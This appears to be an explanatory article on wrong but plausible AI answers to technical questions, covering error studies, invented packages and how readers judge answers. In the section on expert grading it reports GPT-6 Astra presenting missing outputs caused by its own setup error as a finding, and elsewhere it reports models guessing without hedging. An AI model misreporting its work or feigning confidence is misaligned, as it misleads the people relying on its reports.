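# Plausible but wrong AI answers to technical questions, and people's ability to check AI

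## How developers get technical help, and what checking an answer involves

Much of a software developer's work is finding things out, such as which command does a given job, why a program stops with a particular error message, or whether a shortcut is safe. Developers used to consult manuals, colleagues and, after 2008, the public question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Many now ask AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that produce text, including code, in reply to a written request. The replies are quick and often right, but some are wrong even though they read as competent, and the developer who asked may be the only person who could notice the error.

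### A right answer and a plausible wrong one

Suppose someone is building a game in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and wants to sort a list called `scores` from smallest to largest. A plausible answer is `scores.sort()`. JavaScript has a `sort` command that sorts lists, and the line runs without an error message.

The answer is still wrong. The web documentation site MDN explains that the plain command converts the items to text and compares them character by character, so 80 comes before 9 because the character 8 comes before 9. Scores of 9, 80 and 5 are therefore sorted as 5, 80, 9. The right answer is `scores.sort((a, b) => a - b)`, which compares the items as numbers by subtracting one from the other.

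The obvious check is to run the code, but here a test can easily miss the mistake. A developer who tries the wrong line on 3, 1 and 2 gets 1, 2, 3. It also works on 40, 10 and 25, because whole numbers with the same number of digits sort the same way as text and as numbers. Only a list with numbers of different lengths can expose the mistake. To choose such a list on purpose, the developer has to suspect that the command treats numbers as text, and someone who suspected that would have had little need to ask. Checking an answer therefore takes some of the knowledge the developer lacked when asking.

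### What a language model does when it answers

A large language model is a large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an AI company runs a huge collection of text through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the model assigns high probability to the text that actually comes next. A second stage, post-training, steers the model towards helpful replies. To answer a question, the model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. Many products add web search or the ability to run code, but the basic cycle has no step that checks the finished sentence against the facts.

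Grammar, tone and code layout follow regular patterns across millions of documents, so models reproduce them almost without fault. Truth follows such patterns less closely. For example, plain `sort()` is common in correct programs because it is the right command for a list of words, but a model that uses it for a list of numbers has written typical code that is wrong for the task.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mathematically relates a language model's errors in generating text to its errors in a simpler task, labelling statements as valid or invalid when half are valid and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The paper shows that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its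 error rate as a classifier, provided that plausible falsehoods far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

A model will therefore produce some falsehoods wherever its training text has no pattern for telling true from false, even if that text contains no mistakes. Models can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of a setting in a little-used piece of software is probably closer to a birthday than to a spelling rule. Post-training can lower the error rate, but the tests that AI companies use to compare models mostly give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that gives that answer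 when it is unsure.

The wording of AI answers also does little to show which ones are guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five models at the end of May 2026 on 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete version and in one with a key detail removed. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two of Google's Gemma models, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. Raters marked the answers for correctness and for hedges such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The questions covered general knowledge, medicine and law, not code, so the percentages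 should not be applied to programming. Even so, readers of programming answers probably cannot rely on the wording to reveal a mistake.

### How Stack Overflow answers were checked

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow in 2008 as an open site where programmers answer each other's questions. Far fewer people ask there now, but its way of checking answers is a useful comparison. Someone with the sorting problem would write a short title, describe the problem, add the code and post all of it in public, which took effort to do well. In a guide for students, Stack Overflow (2025) directs newcomers to Staging Ground, a separate area where experienced users comment on a question before it goes public.

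Anyone could then read the answers, and users could check them in several ways at once. Those with enough reputation, a points score that rises when others approve of a user's contributions, could vote an answer up or down. Stack Overflow describes a downvote as a signal that a post contains wrong information, is poorly researched or fails to communicate, and it relies on votes to push incorrect content to the bottom. Readers could also comment. It would take only one reader to write "try this with 9 and 80" under an answer that recommended `scores.sort()`. Users could also edit each other's posts, so a correction could replace the mistake.

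Finally, the person who asked could mark one answer as accepted, which gave it a green tick. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, who may leave the mark in place after a better answer arrives. A developer whose test scores all had two digits could accept the wrong sorting line in good faith. Most of Stack Overflow's sister sites also put the accepted answer at the top of the page, but Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about its own sites, lists Stack Overflow among the exceptions, so a better answer can appear above the accepted one there.

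Researchers at the University of Maryland found that Android developers who relied only on Stack Overflow tended to write less secure code than those who used only the official documentation. An answer that works and gets many votes can still contain a security hole that few voters were looking for.

Public checking got much of its strength from the number of readers. If each reader has a 20% chance of spotting a certain mistake and pointing it out, a single reader fails to do so 80% of the time, but the chance that ten independent readers all fail is only about 11% (0.8^10). Real readers are not independent, because people who learned from the same source tend to miss the same things. An obscure question may also attract no readers. But once someone posts a correction, it stays on the page for every later visitor.

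### Private chats and coding agents

When a developer asks an AI system a question in a private chat, no one else reads the answer and can catch a mistake the developer misses. Any correction the developer makes usually stays in the chat, where the next developer with the same problem will not see it.

A developer chatting with an AI also has no bystander to ask what the question left out. "How do I sort this list?" has different answers for words and numbers, and a human expert would probably ask which the list contains. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, the five models requested clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

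The two settings overlap somewhat. Stack Overflow has its own AI tool, AI Assist, which draws first on answers that its community has checked and uses a language model for what they don't cover. A chat also has advantages for a careful user, who can ask for an explanation, request a test or paste in an error message without waiting for a stranger to reply.

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open and change files and run commands. It changes the developer's task more than a chat does. The developer asks for a high-score page and receives a finished one, without anyone asking how to sort the scores. The line `scores.sort()` may be among several hundred new lines spread over a dozen files, and the developer has no reason to stop at it. Agents can test their own work, which helps catch mistakes that make a program crash, but a test that uses scores of 10, 25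 and 40 would still pass here. The developer now has to review code they didn't write and find a mistake without any sign that it's there.

### Where developers looked for answers in 2026

The broadest evidence on where developers look for technical help is Stack Overflow's annual Developer Survey. The 2026 edition was open for seven weeks and received 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Many people skipped some of its 103 questions, and 16,664, a little over half, answered the one about where they look for answers. Of these, 83% search online and 70% ask an AI agent, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026).

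Since the two shares add up to 153%, at least 53% of respondents must do both. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a smaller survey on learning, found a similar overlap. Only 1% used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation and 50% with Stack Overflow. The 83% doesn't measure how many people read human-written answers, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the links, so an online search can also end with an AI answer.

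Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day, and about a third of daily AI users spend four hours a day or more with AI tools. Among AI users, 66% work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots, so finished code is now at least as common a product as a chat answer. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of respondents using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2026 question was worded differently, so it is risky to extend the series to that year.

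All these figures describe people who chose to answer. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) openly invited developers to take part and asked them to pass the invitation on, though the survey platform blocked several countries, including Iran and Cuba. Our World in Data, in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), cautions that the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Developers who have given up Stack Overflow for AI are presumably the hardest to reach this way, so the 70% could be too low. People with strong feelings about AI may also be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire, which could push the figure in either direction.

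When asked how far they trust the output of AI tools, 48% of 14,304 respondents chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". That policy is sensible as long as the verification works, but an easy check can miss an error, as it did for the developer who ran the sorting line on 3, 1 and 2.

### Counting the errors that get through

Two rates determine how much harm wrong answers can do. The error rate is the share of AI answers that contain at least one mistake that matters to the question. An answer that gives the right sorting command and misspells the name of its inventor does not count. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader recognises as wrong. What remains are the undetected errors, the wrong answers that pass the reader's check:

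undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a developer receives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones. Six are caught and four get through. Now a better model arrives and only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, but the developer has come to rely on it and catches just 20% of them. One is caught, and again four get through. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic; measured error rates vary a great deal with the model and the question.)

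| Wrong answers per 100 | Detection rate | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 5 |

Better answers therefore help only if checking does not weaken as fast. Halving the error rate brings no gain once the share of errors that the reader misses has doubled, here from 40% to 80%. The more careful the checker, the smaller the drop in detection that cancels the gain. Someone who catches 90% of 10 wrong answers misses one. If the number of wrong answers falls to 5 but the reader catches only 80% of them, one still gets through. A reader who originally caught fewer than half the errors benefits from the same halving even if they stop checking.

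Developers can also catch a smaller share of errors while checking as carefully as before, because the share also depends on how easy the errors are to notice. If a new model no longer makes mistakes that crash a program but still makes ones like the sorting line, the remaining errors are harder to spot, and a larger share of them will go unnoticed.

The formula counts a wrong sort order in a game the same as a security hole in a payment system, and it doesn't count correct answers that a suspicious reader rejects. It also gives only the rate of undetected errors, but the damage depends on their total number. If 4% of answers contain undetected errors, a developer who increases from 100 answers a month to 300 will have 12 undetected errors a month instead of 4.

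## How often AI answers are wrong, and in what ways

The error rate of AI answers to technical questions varies with the model, how common the question is, and what researchers count as a mistake. Some researchers have checked answers sentence by sentence. Others have compared them with the answers that askers accepted, checked whether recommended software exists, or graded finished work as an employer would. These methods detect different mistakes, so a lower error rate from a newer method is not by itself evidence that AI answers have improved.

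### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

The most detailed count, and one of the oldest, comes from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024). Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's now-obsolete GPT-3.5. They took the questions from a March 2023 copy of the site and pasted the title, text and tags of each into a fresh chat. They chose a balanced sample, with about a third of the questions from the most viewed tenth of the site, a third from the middle and a third from the least viewed tenth, where a question had 42 views on average. Roughly half were posted before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

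Two of the researchers labelled every problem they found in each sentence, using the accepted human answer, official documentation, tutorials and blog posts as references. When they first labelled 20 answers independently, their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote their definitions, reached 0.83 on another 20 answers and then divided the rest between them, so most answers had only one reader. The labelling took about 216 hours.

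In the study, 52% of the answers contained at least one error. An answer counted as wrong if it had a single wrong sentence, which is a stricter standard than counting only the mistakes that matter to the question. But the strictness probably doesn't explain much of the result. The errors most likely to be harmless are misused terms, which appeared in 12% of the wrong answers. Even if those answers had no other errors, counting them as correct would only lower the error rate to about 46%.

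The most common errors, found in 54% of the wrong answers, were conceptual errors, in which ChatGPT misunderstood the question. For example, one person asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which are keywords that control which code other parts of a program can use. ChatGPT replied with the benefits of encapsulation, the general principle behind them. Every sentence in such a reply can be true, so a reader who checks each one may find nothing wrong.

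Factual errors appeared in 36% of the wrong answers. They included links to pages that don't exist and claims that a command solves a problem when it doesn't. Another 28% had code errors, where the example failed to work or gave the wrong output. The remaining type was terminology, such as the heading "perl" above a piece of Python code. (The shares add up to 130% because some answers had errors of more than one type.)

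ChatGPT did worse on questions that few people had viewed and on recent ones:

| Stack Overflow questions | ChatGPT answers with an error (GPT-3.5, 2023) |
|---|---|
| Most viewed tenth | 45% |
| Middle of the range | 54% |
| Least viewed tenth | 58% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 58% |
| About a concept | 52% |
| About how to do something | 53% |
| About a bug | 55% |

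The differences by popularity and date were statistically significant, while those between concepts, instructions and bugs were not. Kabir and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, which contains more text about popular and older topics. Kalai and colleagues similarly expect models to make more errors on facts that appear rarely in the training text. But popular questions may also be easier, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, the error rate was highest on the questions where a developer would have had the most trouble finding a second opinion, since a question with 42 views has probably attracted few knowledgeable readers. The overall 52% also depends on the researchers' mix of questions, so someone who asked ChatGPT only about popular topics would have met fewer errors.

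### Why a quick check of the code finds so little

Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic and 39% were misuse of a function, library or API (application programming interface, the commands a program offers to other software). Another 11% were incomplete code, and only 2% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

Syntax errors are the easiest code errors for a computer to catch. It has to parse code, or work out its grammatical structure, before running it, and most code editors do this while the developer types and underline whatever doesn't parse. But about 269 of the 517 answers were wrong, about 75 of those had code errors, and only 2% of those 75, or one or two answers, had syntax errors. A developer who pasted the code from all 517 answers into an editor and rejected whatever it underlined would have caught those one or two and kept more than 260 wrong answers.

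Running the code catches more. A call to a function that doesn't exist stops the program with an error message, so running the code would have exposed some of the wrong uses of APIs immediately. Wrong logic often runs without an error, as the sorting line `scores.sort()` does. In many of the questions about bugs, Kabir and colleagues saw ChatGPT fix the wrong part of the code. The changed program may run without errors, and the asker finds out that the advice was wrong only by recreating the conditions that caused the original bug.

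Of the wrong answers, 72% had no code errors. Their mistakes were in the explanation or in the choice of what to explain, so even a thorough test of the code would have missed them.

### Agreement with accepted answers in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated this sentence-by-sentence reading on the same scale with current models. The nearest recent comparison, *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used 363 Stack Overflow questions from a specialised field, hardware description languages such as Verilog and VHDL. Engineers use these languages to specify a digital circuit, and other software turns the specification into a physical design. A mistake may surface only late in that process.

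The researchers gave each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5, chosen at random. The model received the question as originally written, with no special instructions, and could not search the web. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience then compared the AI answers with the accepted human ones. They judged that the AI answer fully covered the accepted answer in 50.7% of cases, partly covered it in 41.3% and missed it completely in 7.7%.

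This 49.0% measures disagreement with one human answer, and an answer can disagree and still be right, so its closeness to the 52% from 2023 doesn't show that models have hardly improved. In the 2023 data, Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers differed in some respect from the accepted answer but only 52% contained an error, so at least 26% were different and correct.

An AI answer can also agree with the accepted answer and still be wrong. It may contain everything in the accepted answer but add a second suggestion that is wrong, or the accepted answer may itself be mistaken. Hu and colleagues did not run the answers through design software, because many were code fragments or prose explanations that could not be tested on their own. They also point out that their copy of Stack Overflow is older than the four models, which may have been trained on the accepted answers.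 If so, agreement would be lower on questions that were not in the training data. The study does not establish the models' true error rate, which could be well below 49.0%.

The study more directly measured over-answering, which means giving alternatives and background that the question did not call for. The engineers flagged 65.7% of the AI answers as redundant and 69.1% as verbose, compared with 4.4% and 5.8% of the accepted answers. The redundancy came mostly from offering several overlapping solutions. An AI judge later counted the separate solutions in the models' answers to the same questions and found an average of four per answer, ranging from 3.2 for Gemini-3.1 to 5.5 for GPT-5.4.

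An answer that offers several solutions has several chances to include the accepted one, so full coverage in only half the cases is less impressive than it looks. Offering several solutions also gives the reader more to check. If each of four suggestions independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 66% (0.9^4), and a reader who can't tell which are right may pick a wrong one.

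The engineers could see in the questionnaire which answer came from an AI, so their expectations may have biased their ratings. An engineer who believes that chatbots ramble will probably be quicker to call a long answer verbose. Most questions had a single rater. A second rater relabelled some of them and agreed 91.5% of the time on average, but two raters with the same expectation can agree and both be biased. Expectations alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 65.7% against 4.4%, especially as the separate count of solutions shows a difference in the same direction. The coverage figures are less reliable, because judging whether one technical answer contains the substance of another is more subjective.

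### Packages that do not exist

Researchers can identify some mistakes without an expert. Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. A program can look up each name in the registry, so researchers can check far more answers than they could read.

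*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports such a check on 199,840 Python and JavaScript outputs from five leading models of 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of outputs contained at least one invented name. (The share of outputs can be lower because some mention no package and others contain several invented ones.) These rates are about the same as those of commercial models in 2024, even though models have improved greatly at other things. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse than commercial ones in 2024 but have since caught up.

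When a model invents a package, the developer usually finds out because the install command fails. But in an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and fills the package with malicious code. The installation then succeeds, so the developer's easiest check makes the wrong answer look right. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker can find names worth registering by asking a model.

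So far, few people seem to have registered the names that models invent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. The researchers had accidentally left their list of names public during that time, but the published names were no more likely to be taken than the unpublished ones. Even so, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malicious software, which the registries later removed, and another was registered with malicious code after the tests.

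Even a yes-or-no fact like this is hard to count correctly. An earlier version of the same study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct as used in code. A package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program. For example, Python users install `scikit-image` but write `import skimage`. A researcher who searches the registry for the name used in the program will record a mistake that the model didn't make.

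*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a developer's own computer, shows how much the measured rate of invented packages depends on the counting method. Its detector flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions (21.7%) as invented. When the researchers looked up the flagged names on PyPI, only half were missing, which lowers the rate to about 11%. The detector had flagged the rest because their registry entries looked suspicious. One name, `pil`, accounted for 36 flags. It exists on PyPI, but the established image library is called Pillow. Counting every flag therefore roughly doubles the apparent rate of invention, but checking only whether a name exists misses cases like `pil`, where the package is real but is not the one the developer needs.

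### Outdated advice and questions about whole projects

An answer can also be wrong because it is out of date. The names flagged in *Names Can Hurt* included `haystack`, the former name of a package now called `haystack-ai`. Older training text contains the former name, which was correct at the time. That name still exists on PyPI, so a check for invented packages would not catch the error. The same thing can happen when a library's maintainers rename a command or replace a setting and years of older examples remain online.

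The best evidence on outdated recommendations is indirect and comes from comparing how models do on questions from before and after their training cutoff, the date when their training text ends. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 482 Stack Overflow questions linked to 49 open-source Java projects. Some questions were about a single command, while others depended on how several files or pieces of software worked together. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024 and now outdated. The same two models rated each answer from 1 to 10 against the accepted Stack Overflow answer.

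On questions posted after the cutoff, Claude's average score fell from 6.59 to 5.44 and GPT-4o's from 6.97 to 5.97. Alebachew and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised many of the older answers. Some replies copied accepted Stack Overflow answers almost word for word, including distinctive phrases. The newer questions could also be harder, which would lower the scores even if the models had memorised nothing. But Kabir and colleagues found a similar drop with a different model, and the two results suggest that tests based on old public questions overstate how well models answer new ones.

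Access to the current code helped a little. When the researchers gave Claude tools to search the project's files and trace how its parts depend on each other, its score on questions from after the cutoff rose from 5.44 to 5.68. That was still well below the 6.59 it scored on older questions without tools. Models released since then have later cutoffs and often search the web, so their answers should reflect more recent changes. But every model has a cutoff, and a search helps only if the model runs one and finds the right page.

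The judges gave marks for completeness and concision as well as correctness, so a score of 5.44 does not mean that 54% of the answers were right. Some judges were also more generous than others. On questions that really concerned the linked projects, Claude gave its own answers 5.88 on average, while GPT-4o gave the same answers 7.21. That gap is wider than the drop at the cutoff. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how often the models were wrong, and the difference between scores on older and newer questions is more informative.

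### Finished work, graded by experts

Developers who use coding agents ask for finished work more than for answers, and a finished program can produce the right output but still be hard for another developer to understand or change. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, build a program that works out an evolutionary tree from the DNA of different species. They used 14 requests in a fixed order, ran automatic tests at several stages and then asked volunteer developers to review the code. The reviewers raised many points that the tests could not have shown, especially about whether the code was ready for real use.

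In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch then graded the output against a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work.

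Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This does not mean that their error rate was 35%. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. On the other hand, Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

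One of the failures would have been hard to spot in a finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. The percentage was correct and the interpretation sounded reasonable, so to catch the mistake a reader would have had to check the experiment's setup or know enough about such experiments to question why so many runs had no answer.

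Hong (2026) describes another round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch published in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even the best benchmark scores did not guarantee work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee.

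Expert grading can find faults of judgement that no automatic test would catch, but it is slow, and Epoch's few tasks reflect one organisation's taste in charts and research. The tasks are also harder and more open-ended than most questions developers ask a chatbot. In the October round, the leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. A developer who asks how to sort a list can therefore expect a much better answer than these scores might suggest.

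### How reliable the human answers were

AI error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people are wrong. Kabir and colleagues labelled errors only in ChatGPT's answers, so their study has no human figure to compare with the 52%. Human answers also had faults, as the less secure code in the University of Maryland study showed. Alebachew and colleagues cite earlier research showing that answers go out of date as the software they describe changes, especially advice on configuring software. An accepted answer from 2014 may have been right at the time and still have its green tick after going out of date.

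*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, examined whether the gender suggested by a username affects which answer gets accepted, and found no such bias. It also tested how well askers choose between answers. The researchers paid online workers with jobs in information technology to read short questions, each with two human answers, and pick the better answer. The workers saw only the text, without names, votes or reputation scores. On the 184 questions left after the researchers excluded careless workers, the workers' choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time.

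Picking one of the two answers at random would match the asker's choice about 50% of the time, so 66% is well short of strong agreement. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 73%. The result does not mean that 34% of accepted answers are wrong, because both answers to a question may be correct, and the workers often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Askers also had more information, since they have often tried an answer in their own program before accepting it, while the workers had only a short text.

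The human baseline is therefore uncertain, and this affects the AI figures too, because researchers often grade AI answers against accepted answers, as Hu and colleagues and Alebachew and colleagues did. If a question has two good solutions and the accepted answer gives only one, an AI answer that gives the other scores lower. An AI answer can also score well by repeating an accepted answer that is insecure or out of date, and the results then don't show the error.

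## Why wrong answers sound right

Readers who can't judge the content of an AI answer directly have to go by how it reads. Researchers have studied how an answer's tone, length, stated confidence and structure affect whether people believe it. In most of their experiments, the features that made an answer more convincing did little to help readers notice that it was wrong.

### Tone

For a second part of their study, Kabir and colleagues took 2,000 random Stack Overflow questions and compared the human answers with new ones from GPT-3.5. They used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in psychological categories such as emotion and certainty. For each category they calculated a relative difference:

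relative difference = (average frequency in ChatGPT's answers − average frequency in human answers) / average frequency in human answers

If human answers contained 20 words of some type per 1,000 and ChatGPT's contained 18, the relative difference would be −10%.

| Type of language | ChatGPT compared with human answers (GPT-3.5, 2023) |
|---|---|
| Analytical | +20.65% |
| Confident and influential | +13.01% |
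| Authentic, meaning spontaneous | −38.50% |
| Cause and effect ("because") | +23.94% |
| Tentative ("perhaps") | −10.23% |
| Certain ("always") | −4.23% (not statistically significant) |
| Negative emotion | −34.45% |
| Informal | −53.97% |

(One sentence in the paper reverses the result for authenticity, but it conflicts with the paper's own table.)

ChatGPT's answers had fewer words like "perhaps" and more like "because", which makes them read like settled explanations. Words like "always" were about as common in both sets of answers, so they don't explain why ChatGPT sounded more confident.

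Human answers also included warnings about side effects more often. Someone who recommends `scores.sort((a, b) => a - b)` might add that this changes the original list, which matters if a game also uses the scores in the order the players earned them. Without the warning, the recommendation is still right, but the reader has less reason to wonder what could go wrong.

Kabir and colleagues did not check which of these 2,000 answers were correct, so the figures can't show whether ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded different from its right ones. Their evidence that style affects belief comes from interviews with 12 programmers. When asked why they had believed wrong answers, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions. But the group was small, and people don't always know what persuaded them.

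In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne tested the effect of a chatbot's tone. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was right on three of the questions. Participants agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, even though they were free to search the web. Whether they checked the answers depended mostly on attitudes they already held, such as how much they trusted chatbots.

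### Two gaps between readers and models

The probabilities that a language model computes while producing an answer contain some information about whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

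The researchers used three models that are now outdated. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

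Researchers measured human confidence by asking people to read each question and the model's explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants in the two main experiments each judged 40 answers without seeing the model's internal confidence. Most participants were not experts in the topics.

A small invented example shows the two gaps that the study measured:

| Answer | Correct? | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
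|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 90% |
| B | Yes | 50% | 70% |
| C | No | 60% | 80% |
| D | No | 10% | 80% |

The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's internal confidence. Half of these answers are right. The model's confidence averages 50%, which matches its accuracy, while people's confidence averages 80%, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

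The discrimination gap is how much worse people's confidence is than the model's internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each is scored by the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in three of the four pairs (all except B and C), so it scores 0.75. The readers' confidence is higher for the right answer in only two, so it scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The gap is therefore 0.25. If the readers became 30 points less confident in every answer, the calibration gap would disappear but the discrimination gap would stay the same, because the order of the answers wouldn't change.

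With hundreds of answers, Steyvers and colleagues sorted them into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

They did this once with the model's confidence and once with people's, and the difference between the two errors is their measure of the calibration gap. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations:

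| Model and task | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people were badly overconfident in the answers. On trivia, their calibration error was almost as low as the model's, but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three, at 0.19. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, matters more to someone deciding whether to use a particular answer. A developer may know that a model is right about 60% of the time and still not know whether a given answer is wrong.

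The calibration figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from, so the same level of trust would have been less misplaced on a normal mix of questions.

### Length

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people explanations of three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long ones, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

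People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word ones. Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the stated confidence without regard to the model's internal confidence. If current models affect readers the same way, their overlong answers make errors more convincing, as well as giving readers more to check.

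### Stated confidence

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded. People were least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident with "I am sure". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise found that people were more confident in their decisions when an AI system's certainty was high. Explaining the uncertainty to them made no difference.

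Since readers respond to how sure an answer sounds, Steyvers and colleagues tested what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they paired "not sure" with a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" with 65% to 75%, and "sure" with anything higher. They then kept only the existing ratings where the wording happened to fit this rule, rather than running a new experiment.

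| Model | Calibration error, ordinary wording | Calibration error, matched wording | Discrimination, ordinary wording | Discrimination, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.649, up from 0.589. Another experiment, with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations, gave similar results.

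Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to choose an answer, and matched wording did not make their choices more accurate. Someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still doesn't know whether to pick B, C or D. But a developer who doubts an answer can look for another source or run a test.

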